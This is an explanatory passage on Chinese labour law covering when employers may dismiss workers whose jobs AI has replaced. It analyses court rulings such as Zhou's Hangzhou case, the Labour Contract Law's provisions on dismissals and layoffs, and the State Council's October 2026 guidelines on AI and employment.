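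Reinstatement can also cost a company more than paying double compensation. According to Lu, back pay now runs from the day after the dismissal until the worker returns, whereas courts in some regions used to start from a later date. If the worker in the example won their job back after 15 months, back pay at full salary would be 375,000 yuan, compared with 150,000 yuan in double compensation, and the company would still have to employ them. Even a worker who would prefer to leave can use this potential cost to negotiate a larger settlement.

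### The lawful ways to cut jobs

In discussing the case of Liu, the Beijing map data collector, the law firm Taylor Wessing points employers to two other articles of the statute, Article 36 on ending a contract by mutual agreement and Article 41 on economic layoffs. An employer can also wait for a fixed-term contract to expire.

The simplest way to end the contract is by mutual agreement. Article 36 requires no reason, so a company can tell a worker that AI now does their job and offer them money to leave. If the company made the proposal, it owes at least ordinary severance. The worker can refuse, and rulings like Zhou's give them more reason to hold out for a better offer. In the example, an employer that would owe 150,000 yuan if it lost in court has reason to offer well over 75,000, and a worker who wants to avoid a year of litigation has reason to accept less than 150,000. Lu notes,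 however, that the Supreme People's Court treats agreements to waive social insurance contributions as void, even as part of a negotiated exit.

When a fixed-term contract expires, the employer can decline to renew it and pay ordinary severance. It owes no severance if the worker turned down a renewal on the same or better terms. But under Article 14, a worker who has completed two consecutive fixed terms, or ten years with the same employer, can generally insist on an open-ended contract, which has no expiry date. Kang's employer faced this limit. Non-renewal is therefore most useful with recent recruits, and it won't help a company that wants to automate a job partway through a worker's term.

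Article 41, the provision that deals directly with technology, allows economic layoffs on four grounds: a restructuring under the bankruptcy law, serious difficulties in production or business, a major change in the objective economic circumstances behind the contracts, and a change in what the company produces or how it operates, which expressly includes "major technological innovation". The last ground applies only if the company has already changed its employees' contracts and still needs to cut staff, so retraining and reassignment are relevant here too.

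The company must need to lay off at least 20 people, or a smaller number that makes up at least 10 per cent of its workforce, so the minimum for a company with 100 employees is ten. It has to explain the situation to the trade union or to all its staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views, and report its plan to the labour authorities. The statute does not mention approval by the authorities.

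The company must also give priority to keeping workers who have open-ended or longer fixed-term contracts, and those who are their family's only earner and support a child or an elderly relative. If it hires again within six months, it must tell the people it laid off and prefer them to other equally suitable candidates. Workers who are laid off receive ordinary severance. Article 42 protects some workers from dismissal under either Article 40 or Article 41, including those who are pregnant or on medical leave, and those with 15 years' service who are within five years of retirement.

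This helps to explain why courts resist treating AI as a "major change" under Article 40(3). Legislators had already provided for job losses caused by new technology and required a procedure involving the union and the authorities. If a company could use Article 40(3) for the same purpose, it could avoid that procedure by dismissing people one at a time.

But it also gives a larger company some reason to delay job cuts and make them together, which a judge worried about job losses would be unlikely to want. A company with 1,000 employees that automates the work of 20 quality checkers may be able to lay off all of them lawfully, with ordinary severance. If it automates the work of only one, it cannot use Article 41, and under the reasoning in Zhou's case it cannot use Article 40(3) either. A company with ten employees could meet the Article 41 threshold by dismissing one.

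Article 41 may be harder to use than this suggests. The employers of Zhou, Liu, Wei and Kang all relied on Article 40(3), so those rulings do not settle how much automation makes an innovation "major". A chatbot subscription might not be enough. Rebuilding a mapping business around automated collection, as Liu's employer did, looks much more likely to qualify, but the published accounts do not show whether his department was large enough to reach the threshold.

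An employer might also try Article 40(2), which allows it to dismiss someone who cannot do their job, but only if they still cannot do it after training or a transfer. A company could use this against a worker who fails to master new AI tools. It would not have worked against Zhou, since no account suggests he did his job badly.

### A ban or a price?

The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* gives the clearest version of the claim that China has banned AI layoffs. According to the article, a company that automates a role must move the worker to another role on comparable terms or keep employing them in work it no longer needs. *China is trying to stop AI from becoming a layoff machine*, by Tolomia (2026) for the business site Quartz, similarly reports that companies cannot dismiss people simply to replace them with AI.

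This is largely true. If the Hangzhou and Beijing reasoning holds, a company acting alone cannot lawfully dismiss one employee because AI can do the job, unless it is small enough for Article 41 to apply. Offering more severance does not change that, and neither does an excellent reassignment offer, because if the worker refuses the new job, the company still has no ground for dismissal.

But the statute does not generally require a company to find a comparable job for everyone whose work it automates. The company can negotiate a departure, let a fixed term expire or, if enough people are affected, use a provision that names technological innovation as a reason for layoffs. Calling this a ban on AI layoffs also makes the rule sound more specific to AI than it is. Chinese employers need a statutory ground for every dismissal, and saving money on one employee does not qualify. A company would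 have had no better case if it had dismissed Zhou because it had found a person willing to do his job for 15,000 yuan.

Nothing in the ruling supports a subheading in *Chinese court rules companies can't fire workers just because AI is cheaper*, an article on the technology news site Tom's Hardware, which suggests that firing a worker for cheaper AI "may be a crime". The remedies for an unlawful dismissal are reinstatement and compensation, and the law reserves criminal liability for conduct such as beating workers or using violence to force them to work.

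PC Gamer's *No, China hasn't made it illegal to fire humans and replace them* takes the opposite view, that companies can still replace people with AI but will be "paying through the nose for it". This fits Zhou's case quite well, since he did not return to his job and the company had to pay him. It also fits the cases of Wei and Kang, whose employers had to top up severance they had already paid.

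For the hypothetical worker, though, 150,000 yuan is only six months' salary. An employer whose software costs very little to run would recover that in six months, and a lawful dismissal would have cost only two or three months' pay less. Liu had worked for his company for almost fifteen and a half years, so double compensation would come to about 31 months' pay if the cap did not apply. The rule therefore deters employers most from unlawfully dismissing their longest-serving staff, and rather little from doing so to someone hired two years ago.

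More importantly, an employer cannot insist on paying compensation instead of taking the worker back. A worker can ask for reinstatement, and if a court finds that the contract can continue, the company has to take them back however much money it offers. "China has only raised the price" is therefore wrong about the law, though it is a fair prediction of how most of these disputes will end, particularly in cities where courts prefer to award money. An employer that pays double compensation has still broken the law, and it has avoided reinstatement only because the worker did not want the job or could not get it back.

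In practice, many employers may pay less than either reading implies. Eli Friedman, a Cornell University labour scholar, told NPR that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its labour laws rigorously. Enforcement then depends largely on workers bringing claims themselves. If a company dismisses ten people like the one in the example, pays each of them 100,000 yuan and loses to the two who sue, its total cost rises from 1 million yuan to at most 1.15 million.

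## What force the ruling has in other Chinese cases

A worker who sues in another Chinese city will want to cite Zhou's case, but the court there does not have to follow it. Chinese judges work from statutes and from the Supreme People's Court's formal interpretations of them. The news coverage makes the ruling sound binding by calling it a precedent, which in England or the United States is a decision that lower courts must follow in cases with similar facts. Chen and Qin call it a "significant precedent for labor rights", and the New York Times article in The Star and Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, both use the phrase "precedent-setting".

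Some Chinese cases do carry weight beyond the parties, but how much depends largely on who selected and published them.

### From ordinary judgments to guiding cases

An ordinary judgment settles one dispute, but it can influence others through the appeal system. A Hangzhou district judge who accepted the argument that failed in Zhou's case could expect the intermediate court to overturn the decision. That court does not hear appeals from Chengdu, in the south-western province of Sichuan, so a judge there does not face the same risk.

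Typical cases are edited versions of decided cases. The legal scholar Susan Finder writes in *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*, on her blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, that they guide lower courts, signal policy and teach the public about the law, but that no authoritative document defines or ranks them. Those that the Supreme People's Court prints in its Gazette generally carry the most weight, and those that a local court selects carry less. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that eight AI cases the Beijing Internet Court published as typical in September 2025 may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court also designates them as typical.

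The Supreme People's Court publishes reference cases in the People's Court Case Database, which it launched in early 2024. The database held 5,216 of them by 23 December 2025. The main drafters of its rules say that reference cases outrank all other cases except guiding cases.

Guiding cases are the closest thing in China to precedent in the English or American sense. The Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee must approve each one. When a later case resembles a guiding case in its basic facts and legal issues, the judge should refer to the guiding case's "main points of adjudication". Guo Feng, a former judge quoted by Finder, describes guiding cases as "de facto binding".

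Zhou's case is an ordinary appeal judgment that the Hangzhou court also published as a typical case. None of the reports on it describes it as a guiding case or as part of the database. Zhang (2026) writes in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (South China Morning Post) that the court wanted its judgment seen as an "exemplary case" that could guide future rulings. "Exemplary" is another translation of "typical", and the "special designation" that The Star mentions appears to refer to the same status. Other courts can follow the ruling, as Jiang told the New York Times, but they don't have to.

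Publication still gives the ruling some influence. Finder reports that Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, likes to convey policy through typical cases because formal interpretations take longer to write. Lawyers and companies' in-house counsel read them for that reason, and their rules sometimes appear in the minutes of judicial conferences. A judge who has never handled an AI dismissal may well find the Hangzhou reasoning useful. But the ruling is only persuasive, and the judge may find other cases more convincing, including any that favour the employer.

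### Other workers who lost their jobs to software

A weaker claim than "precedent" is that Zhou's case belongs to a consistent line of decisions. Michigan Public reports that courts and arbitration panels in several Chinese cities have sided with employees displaced by AI. The best-documented disputes are these:

| Worker | What replaced the work | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui, Shanghai data analyst | An ERP system | Dismissed May 2017 | Employer won in court |
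| Liu, Beijing map data collector | AI-led data collection | Dismissed December 2024 | Worker won at arbitration and in two courts |
| Zhou, Hangzhou quality supervisor | Large language models | Dismissed January 2025 | Worker won at arbitration and in two courts |
| Wei, Guangzhou graphic designer | AI drawing software | Case published June 2026 | Employer won at arbitration, worker won in two courts |
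| Kang, Yantai cashier | An automated finance system | Case published November 2026 | Worker won in court |

Press reports sometimes also cite a Guangzhou ruling from 2024. Wang wrote in May 2026 that a graphic designer in the city had lost his job to AI in a case that "occurred in 2024", and that the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court had treated the use of AI as a business decision. This is probably Wei's case. The court and occupation match, and Wang's remark that companies cannot pass the risks of normal technological upgrades to employees is close to what Wei's judge wrote. The year may refer to the dismissal, since the court only publicised Wei's case in June 2026. No report confirms the match, but none describes a second Guangzhou designer, so it seems best to treat them as one case.

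Wei lost at arbitration. He had argued that the company was still running its design business and only wanted to cut labour costs. According to China Youth Daily, the courts later gave weight to the fact that the company had offered him no training, either in working with AI or in more advanced design, between installing the tool and dismissing him. If Wei had accepted the arbitrators' decision, the company would have paid nothing more, and the dispute would probably never have reached the newspapers.

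Gui's employer, a retailer, won outright. Gui argued that his position still existed and that the proposed move to store management was unreasonable. The court rejected both arguments and found that the retailer had negotiated in good faith. L&E Global concludes that Shanghai is slightly more lenient towards employers than other regions.

Older software rather than AI took over Gui's work, but Article 40(3) does not distinguish between kinds of software, so the Shanghai court faced the same legal question as the other courts.

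Gui's case differs from the rest in the quality of the offer. The other four employers made a poor offer or could not show that they had made a real one, so each would have lost even if the judges had accepted that new technology was a major change. The results alone could mean either that a company can never use its own adoption of AI as a ground under Article 40(3), or that it can if it first makes the worker a decent offer.

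The reasoning in Liu's and Zhou's cases supports the stricter rule, because the judges rejected the employers' main argument as well as faulting their conduct. The test that the Guangzhou judge Chen Shiyuan described to China National Radio is more flexible, because the answer depends on the industry and the job. Employers have also won cases that didn't involve software. The Shanghai quality manager who lost in 2015, for example, had turned down the same job at the same pay. Outside Shanghai, a good offer has not always been enough for the employer to win. The Jilin High Court ruled for Qiu, the regional sales manager, whose company had offered him the same grade and pay but in a city far from home.

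It is also hard to tell how often employers win, because courts and agencies choose which cases to publicise. The New York Times counted three AI rulings that the authorities had highlighted by May 2026, all in favour of workers. A court publishing cases for International Workers' Day is unlikely to pick one that the worker lost, and a company that wins has little reason to announce that it replaced a worker with AI. Gui's case reached English readers through a lawyers' note. The shortage of known recent employer victories is therefore weak evidence that employers have won few cases.

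The Star's article also overstates the cases when it reports that judges have ruled out AI as a justification for "mass layoffs". The decisions in the table concern individual dismissals under Article 40(3), and none settles when a company can use Article 41 for economic layoffs.

### What the national authorities have said

A formal interpretation or a guiding case from the Supreme People's Court could settle the disagreement, but neither of the two relevant documents the court has issued since the summer of 2025 does so. The first, its August 2025 interpretation on labour disputes, contains the limits on reinstatement but does not address AI dismissals. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Labor Dispute Interpretation II and the Work of the Supreme People’s* (2025) describes the interpretation as one of the few to attract wide public attention.

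On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules on AI disputes, the 24-article *Opinions on Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. The court's summary (2026) covers deepfakes, personal data, consumer protection, self-driving cars, copyright, patents, evidence and crime, but does not mention employment. The preamble names eight statutes as the basis for the Opinions, and the Labour Contract Law is not among them.

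The document more likely omits AI dismissals because its drafters had other disputes in mind than because the judges had doubts about Zhou's case. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship*, the court's leading intellectual property judges revealed in April that it was preparing the document. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, says the drafters left two copyright questions open because opinion was so divided: whether AI-generated content can have copyright, and how to treat companies that train models on other people's work without permission. He did not list AI dismissals as unsettled. Finder also points out that "opinions" are generally policy documents, so even an article on dismissals would have had less formal force than an interpretation.

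The Opinions suggest that national guidance might first appear in the case database, which Article 22 tells courts to make full use of. *技术不是“免责牌”*, in the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily (2026), reports that the drafters plan to address the questions they left open through reference cases and an online question-and-answer service for judges, and to write firm rules later. If the court handles AI dismissals in the same way, a database entry could come well before any new interpretation, and it would immediately carry more weight than the Hangzhou court's own publication.

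The human resources ministry has treated the subject as employment policy. Wang reports that in early 2026 it promised to speed up work on a system to monitor AI's effect on jobs and warn of losses early. Such a system would not help an arbitrator decide whether a particular dismissal was lawful. Beijing's municipal bureau, which publicised Liu's case, does not set rules for the rest of the country. As of December 2026, neither the ministry nor the Supreme People's Court is known to have issued a national rule on AI dismissals.

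### Does the law need changing?

As AI cases multiplied, experts told the South China Morning Post in June 2026 that the lack of a unified legal framework was making them harder to handle. The State Council had said in May that it was working on "comprehensive legislation". But the experts were discussing AI disputes in general, and a general AI law could leave out employment, as the Opinions did.

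Other proposals address dismissals directly. Yin (2024), in *人工智能时代基于“客观情况发生重大变化”的解雇研究*, argues that replacing people with AI differs from the outside events that Article 40(3) was meant for, and that the existing rules fit it badly. Yin, then a doctoral student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wants the law to require employers to retrain workers. The article also recommends keeping the contract-law doctrine of changed circumstances out of Article 40(3). That doctrine allows courts to revise or end a contract that unforeseen events have made unfair, and Beijing's Answer 79 borrows much of its language. Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, proposes requiring companies to submit an employment impact report to regulators before large-scale AI deployment replaces workers.

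Pressure for an answer is unlikely to come only from technology companies. Workers' Daily (2026), in *“岗位被AI替代，公司把我解雇了！”合法吗？*, reported in February that AI replacement was one of the main topics among trade union delegates at Shanghai's annual political meetings. In figures it cited from the recruitment company Zhaopin, 10.3 per cent of workers said their employer already used "digital employees", nearly half of which did outward-facing work such as customer service and sales.

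Hong Guibin, a Shanghai employment lawyer, disagrees that there is a gap in the law. He told China Youth Daily that these disputes test how courts apply existing rules to new technology. He thinks a court should consider the company's business and market, what the worker actually did, whether all of that work had to disappear, and what the company did to find the worker another position.

Hong is right about most of the reported cases, since judges did not need a new statute to rule for Zhou, Wei or Kang. But his list of factors leaves open whether an employer's own decision to adopt AI can ever be a major change, and Beijing and Shanghai have differed on this point. One clear sentence in a formal interpretation would settle it without an AI law, whereas a duty to retrain workers or file impact reports would probably need legislation.

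### Using the ruling in another province

Suppose a company in Chengdu replaces a customer service agent with a chatbot and relies on Article 40(3) to dismiss her, and no provincial guidance deals with AI. How much Zhou's case helps her depends on what the company offered her.

If the company offered her only money, she has a very strong claim. The national statute requires employers to negotiate new terms, so she would hardly need the Hangzhou ruling. If the company offered her a lower post at 40 per cent less pay, her case is almost identical to Zhou's. A Chengdu judge could still disagree with the Hangzhou ruling, but she would probably win, because in none of the reported decisions did a court accept a pay cut that large.

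The outcome is much less certain if she turned down a job at the same rank and pay, with training. Her dismissal would still be unlawful under the reasoning in the Beijing and Hangzhou cases, and she would have the stronger case, since recent rulings mostly treat adopting AI as the company's own choice. But her employer could cite Gui's case and Chen's test, and would have a real chance of winning, especially in Shanghai.

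She should base her claim on the statute and use Zhou's case to show how another court has applied it. If she loses at arbitration, she should consider suing, as Wei did. Her employer needs a written record of a real offer, but should not assume that a generous offer makes the dismissal lawful.

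## What the October 2026 guidelines ask of employers and officials

The General Office of the State Council wrote the October guidelines for officials. They give workers no new rights against an employer, so the customer service agent in Chengdu could mention them to a judge but could not base a lawsuit on them.

The guidelines are an "opinion", like the Supreme People's Court's September document on AI disputes. The State Council General Office's *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026) is addressed to provincial governments and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council. The office issued it with the State Council's approval as Guobanfa [2026] No. 29, a number from the office's own series, dated it 16 October and published it a week later.

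*人工智能就业风险审查*, Zhang Ying's 2026 commentary for Internet Law Review, classes the guidelines as an administrative normative document, which is neither a statute nor an administrative regulation. Such a document can direct officials and public spending but cannot amend the Labour Contract Law, so Articles 40 and 41 apply unchanged. The guidelines contain no penalties, and a company that ignores them breaks the law only if its conduct was already unlawful.

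The document has 18 items in six areas, which Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists as job creation, employment-friendly adoption of AI, digital skills, employment services, labour and social security protections, and employment risks. Much of it promotes AI. The first four items, for instance, cover new AI industries, cheap tools for small businesses, start-ups, and new occupations such as AI trainer. Items 6, 7 and 12 deal most directly with displaced workers. No item contains a numerical target or deadline.

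Local governments and ministries must carry out the guidelines in ways that suit their own conditions. Human resources departments and development and reform departments at each level coordinate the work, as Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports.

### Where AI should go first

Item 6 begins by setting out that AI should spread first to jobs that are short of labour or dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, the General Office wants caution about the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI use to minimise the impact on workers (translation from Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

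The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, which is normal in official prose but makes it unclear who must be cautious. The General Office was writing to governments and ministries, so the sentence most likely applies to officials, for instance when they award subsidies or review projects. It does not limit how fast a private factory can automate.

The two instructions can also conflict. *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (Beijing News, 2026) cites Lou Lingtong, the head of a Zhejiang robotics company, as saying that clothing makers constantly need to replace workers who retire or leave. A clothing factory can therefore be both labour-intensive and short of labour, which gives officials one reason to speed up its adoption of robots and another to slow it down. It probably makes more sense to apply item 6 job by job than industry by industry, because a robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody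 out of work, although it does leave one fewer opening for job seekers.

Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, argues in *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026), a commentary for China Youth Daily, that the caution does not restrict innovation. Shen reads it as a call for officials to plan the order and timing of adoption so that the losses do not all come at once. Zhang Jie, a professor at Renmin University, similarly argues in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026) that workers can move to other industries or learn new skills if change is gradual. Neither speaks for the government, but the wording supports them because scope, pace and intensity are all matters of degree.

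In September, Jiangsu, a manufacturing province north of Shanghai, had raised a firmer idea in its employment measures. According to Beijing News, the measures listed a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries as an idea to explore. They did not set a uniform rate, and the General Office did not adopt the idea.

### The unemployment buffer period

In the rest of item 6, the General Office encourages companies to explore setting up an "unemployment buffer period" and, when they roll out AI on a large scale, to tell affected workers in advance and help them change jobs. Because the office only encourages these steps, all of them are voluntary, including the early notice. It asks companies only to explore a buffer period, not to set one up.

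This was the first time the term had appeared in a national policy document, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). Jiangsu's September measures had already used it, and also presented it as something to explore. The English-language reports by Xinhua, Global Times and Yicai Global all leave the term out.

The General Office did not define the term. Beijing News points out that no national standard sets how long the period should last or what the worker should earn during it. Knews' *失业缓冲期首现国家政策文件* (2026), a news commentary, adds that "large-scale" adoption still needs a definition and that no rules cover how to hold companies to account.

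It is unclear when the period would fall. The reference to early notice suggests it would come before the contract ends, like a longer notice period, but the word "unemployment" suggests it would come afterwards, like a supplement to severance.

For the hypothetical worker on 25,000 yuan a month, whose statutory severance is 75,000 yuan, three extra months on full pay would cost the employer another 75,000 yuan. Three months of access to job listings after the contract ends would cost almost nothing. As things stand, a company could call either arrangement a buffer period.

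It could also apply the term "buffer period" to the 30 days' warning that the law already requires before an economic layoff, or before a dismissal under Article 40 unless the employer pays an extra month's wages. A buffer period only helps workers if it gives them more than this.

Beijing News describes a woman surnamed Guo who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. At first AI produced the translations and she corrected them. Then her company gave AI the whole job to save on labour costs and abolished her post. She negotiated to stay on for a month while she looked for another job, which is about as long as the statutory notice period.

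Extra time also helps little if a worker has no other job to move into. The same article contrasts Guo with Yuchen, a customer service agent at the online retailer JD.com who had worried that a chatbot would replace him. He became an AI trainer, and his nearly ten years with customers helped him find and fix the chatbot's mistakes. JD.com told reporters that it had helped several thousand people make such changes over about two years. A small firm with one customer service agent is unlikely to have such a job, so its worker would depend on public training or on finding another employer.

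Companies may already have some public money to spend on this. In July, the human resources ministry and three other departments extended a scheme that refunds part of the previous year's unemployment insurance contributions to employers that laid off few or no workers. Xinhua's *支持企业稳岗扩岗 政策“两延续一优化”* (2026) reports that large companies can get back up to 30 per cent and smaller ones up to 60 per cent, and that they can spend the refund on retraining staff for other posts. A company with no more than 30 insured employees can lay off up to a fifth of them and still qualify. Unlike item 6, this scheme gives employers a financial reason to keep people, though the refund may be small compared with the wages AI would save.

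A company could make a buffer period binding by writing it into its employment contracts. Its workers could then presumably sue for breach of contract if the company didn't provide one. Workers without such a term in their contracts have no legal claim to a buffer period.

### Employment risk assessment

Item 7 has more force because it instructs officials who already have a decision to make. When they review AI projects in "market access fields" (broadly, activities that need official permission), they must assess the employment risk at the same time if the project could have a relatively large impact on jobs. For projects in other fields, they assess it "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them much freer to decide when an assessment is worthwhile.

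Beijing News cautions that this does not create a new approval step for every AI project. A company that subscribes to a chatbot to answer customers would probably not go through any review that could include an assessment, even if it then dismissed its whole customer service team.

The General Office gave no list of industries, no threshold for a large impact and no method of assessment. More seriously, it did not say what should happen after a bad result. Officials might reject the project, ask for a retraining plan or simply file the report. The only follow-up required in item 7 is for "relevant departments", not the company, to coordinate support for workers changing jobs.

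Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had already tried assessing the employment impact of major projects. The developer first submitted a self-assessment. The county's human resources department then made its own assessment, and could bring in outside experts and other departments. The criteria included the number of jobs, job stability, and workers' income and protections. By the end of November 2025, the county had assessed 13 projects.

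Beijing News gives two of the results. One project needed specialists in AI data modelling whom the county could not supply, so officials began to work out how to train people. They postponed another, a platform for operating a virtual power plant, because companies had difficulty registering locally and the project would create too little employment. These cases show that an assessment can change a decision, but neither involved AI replacing existing workers, the risk that item 7 mainly addresses.

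Zhang Ying regards item 7 as the most significant part of the document, because later rules could turn the assessment into a real checkpoint. Zhang also warns that officials will miss many of the job losses if they rely on what companies report. If AI allows three people to do the work of ten, for example, the company can remove the other seven by citing poor performance or reorganisation, and never report that AI replaced anyone.

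Hiring freezes would be even harder to detect. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told Beijing News that AI currently replaces mostly particular tasks, and that companies may respond by recruiting fewer people. Nobody loses a job in that case, so there is no affected worker to notify under item 6. An assessor would have to estimate how many people the company would otherwise have hired.

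### Services, benefits and rights at work

Under Item 12, officials are to provide careers advice, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business to workers who have already been affected, and to pay their unemployment insurance on time and in full. The General Office limited both instructions with the phrase "according to regulations" and restricted the services to workers who "meet the conditions". The item therefore concerns existing benefits and does not create a new one for people displaced by AI.

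Under the Social Insurance Law, as Beijing News summarises it, workers can claim unemployment insurance if they and their employer have contributed for at least a year, they lost the job involuntarily, and they have registered as unemployed and are looking for work. The unemployment insurance fund also pays their basic medical insurance contributions while they receive the benefit. A worker who resigns after being offered a lower post could have trouble showing that the job loss was involuntary.

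Suqian, a city in Jiangsu, had introduced a more specific version of item 12 in July, for people who struggle to find work after technology has replaced their jobs. *宿迁市推出八项措施促进新型就业困难人员就业* (Cui and Gao, 2026) reports that the city keeps a register of them and offers each person one careers session, one explanation of the available policies, five job openings and one training course or internship. The city also provides market stalls free or at low cost, and temporary public jobs in areas such as traffic assistance and parcel handling. These jobs might support someone for a while, but they pay far less than Zhou's 25,000 yuan a month.

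Item 13 covers people who are still at work. Officials are to study how to protect workers' basic rights when people and machines share tasks, improve the arrangements for negotiating over those rights, and urge companies to respect the law on pay, rest and safety. They are also to regulate the use of AI in personnel management. The abuses listed are discrimination, fake job advertisements and violations of privacy or of the right to rest. The item would cover a company that uses an algorithm to reject older applicants, but its list of abuses does not include dismissing someone because AI can do the job.

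Two neighbouring items could also affect displaced workers. Item 11 calls for wider use of AI in the mediation and arbitration of labour disputes, so AI may be used in the first stage of a worker's challenge to a dismissal over AI. Item 14 would expand a pilot scheme that insures people in new forms of employment against injuries at work, which matters to office workers who move to delivery jobs. The scheme covered 25.1 million people by January, according to *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026).

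### Monitoring and response

The last three items call for the government to monitor AI's effects on employment. Under item 16, departments are to share data on AI industries and employment and build models that give early warning of job losses in a region or industry. Item 17 calls for a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how the demand for skills is changing. It also provides for a group of research centres on AI and employment.

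Item 18 adds AI to the risks covered by the government's existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment, and calls for contingency plans. It also directs officials to respond jointly to AI-related risks in labour relations. The emphasis is on large numbers, so officials might step in if several call centres in one city closed, but one quality checker losing his job would hardly show up in a regional model.

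### Who has to act

The General Office chose its verbs carefully enough that they are worth sorting. The table runs roughly from the weakest wording to the strongest.

| Wording | What it applies to | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| "Encourage" | Buffer period, early notice and help in changing jobs (item 6) | Companies, if they choose to |
| "Guide" | Steering innovation resources towards work that creates jobs (item 7) | Officials |
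| "Steadily and cautiously manage" | AI in labour-intensive industries (item 6) | Nobody named, presumably officials |
| "Urge" | Companies' compliance with existing law on pay, rest and safety (item 13) | Officials, presumably the labour authorities |
| "Establish" and "carry out" | Employment risk assessment (item 7) | Officials who review projects |
| "Must" | Coordinating support for workers changing jobs (item 7) | "Relevant departments" |
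| "Pay on time and in full" | Unemployment insurance (item 12) | The authorities that pay the benefit |

The General Office gives its firmest instructions to officials and mostly encourages employers. The main exception is item 13, under which officials are to press companies to do things the law already requires. The General Office tells officials to establish a system of risk assessment, but it only encourages companies to explore establishing a buffer period.

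Even the firm instructions depend on superiors checking that officials follow them. A mayor whose city skips the assessments might have to explain this to the province, but the document sets no deadline for starting them.

### How the policy developed

Risk assessment is older than the current concern about AI. Beijing News traces it to a 2024 central opinion on putting employment first, which required officials to consider job creation and the risk of unemployment when deciding on major policies and projects. The State Council applied the idea to AI in its August 2025 opinion on the "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, that opinion called for stronger assessment of employment risks and for steering innovation towards areas that create jobs. Item 7 repeats both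 points. The "AI Plus" opinion also proposed adjusting the level of automation in manufacturing to keep employment stable, an early form of the caution in item 6. That October, Hunan province followed with its own plan, which included risk assessments.

On 27 January 2026 the human resources ministry announced that it was drafting a document on AI and the job market. *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) reports that the ministry also promised targeted support for key industries and for groups such as university graduates. The October guidelines are probably the document the ministry was drafting, although the General Office issued them. This gave them a wider reach, since the General Office can pass on instructions to every ministry and province with the State Council's approval.

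The government work report in March set targets for the year of more than 12 million new urban jobs and an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5 per cent. Zou (2026), in *China to streamline its employment structure*, puts the average rate for the first five months at 5.2 per cent, the same as in 2025. So officials were preparing for job losses that had not yet shown up in the unemployment rate. That rate can also miss pay cuts, because a displaced worker who takes a job at half the pay no longer counts as unemployed.

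The phrase "employment-friendly" in the guidelines' title comes from the outline of the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The Paper's *促进高质量充分就业* (2026) explains that the outline also called for better assessment of how major policies and projects affect employment.

On 17 June the State Council released a separate plan for employment over the same five years. Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that it followed a broader action plan on jobs in May and set out nine priority areas. Its measures on AI included new occupations, training and support for people changing careers. Zhang Ying adds that it created named programmes for AI job creation and for workers changing jobs, and set a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year. The October document is vaguer about numbers partly because the June plan had already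 provided some.

### Developments since October

As of early December 2026, no ministry is known to have explained how companies should run a buffer period or how officials should assess a project's employment risk. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to produce detailed rules within one or two years. Zhang advises companies to start keeping records before then, noting each AI project's likely effect on jobs when they approve it and keeping proof of any retraining they provide. The forecast is one commentator's, but the records would be easy to keep and could be useful in a dispute over dismissal even if it proves wrong.

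Jiangsu has announced the most extensive plans. Its September package contained 19 measures, and Xinhua Daily's *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026) reports a five-year target of 3 million subsidised training places, including 1 million in AI. The article does not mention the buffer period, which suggests that the idea attracted little notice before the General Office adopted it.

The province followed this with a five-year employment plan, dated 22 November and published on 5 December. *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (Jiangsu provincial government, 2026) tells officials to consider employment before they issue major policies, and to be careful with any policy that would clearly reduce it. The province will also include employment in its assessments of risks to social stability, and monitor recruitment, utility, credit and wage data for early signs of trouble. The plan cites the June national plan and the province's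 own development plan as its basis, so these measures may well have been in preparation before the General Office published its guidelines.

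## How the ruling and the guidelines are related

Jiangsu's November plan came out after the October guidelines but probably did not grow out of them. It is just as easy to misjudge the connection between the guidelines and the Hangzhou ruling, which appeared about six months apart and both concern workers who lose their jobs to AI. Someone who connects them could mean any of four things:

- the General Office cited the ruling
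- the General Office turned the ruling into a national rule
- the ruling prompted the government to write the guidelines
- the court and the General Office were carrying out the same policy

The guidelines' text disproves the claims that they cite the ruling and that they set a national rule. The dates make it unlikely that the ruling prompted the guidelines. The idea that both reflect a shared policy is partly right, but it explains why the court publicised Zhou's case better than why he won.

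### No citation and no national rule

The Chinese text of the guidelines does not mention the Hangzhou court, Zhou's case or any other judgment. It also contains nothing on severance or the grounds for dismissal. Labour arbitration comes up once, in item 11, where the General Office calls for wider use of AI in handling disputes.

The guidelines don't create a national rule because they don't address when an employer can end a contract. The General Office could, for instance, have told arbitration commissions that adopting AI is not a major change in objective circumstances. It didn't, so Beijing and Shanghai still disagree on that point. Whether a company follows the guidelines therefore doesn't determine whether it can lawfully dismiss someone.

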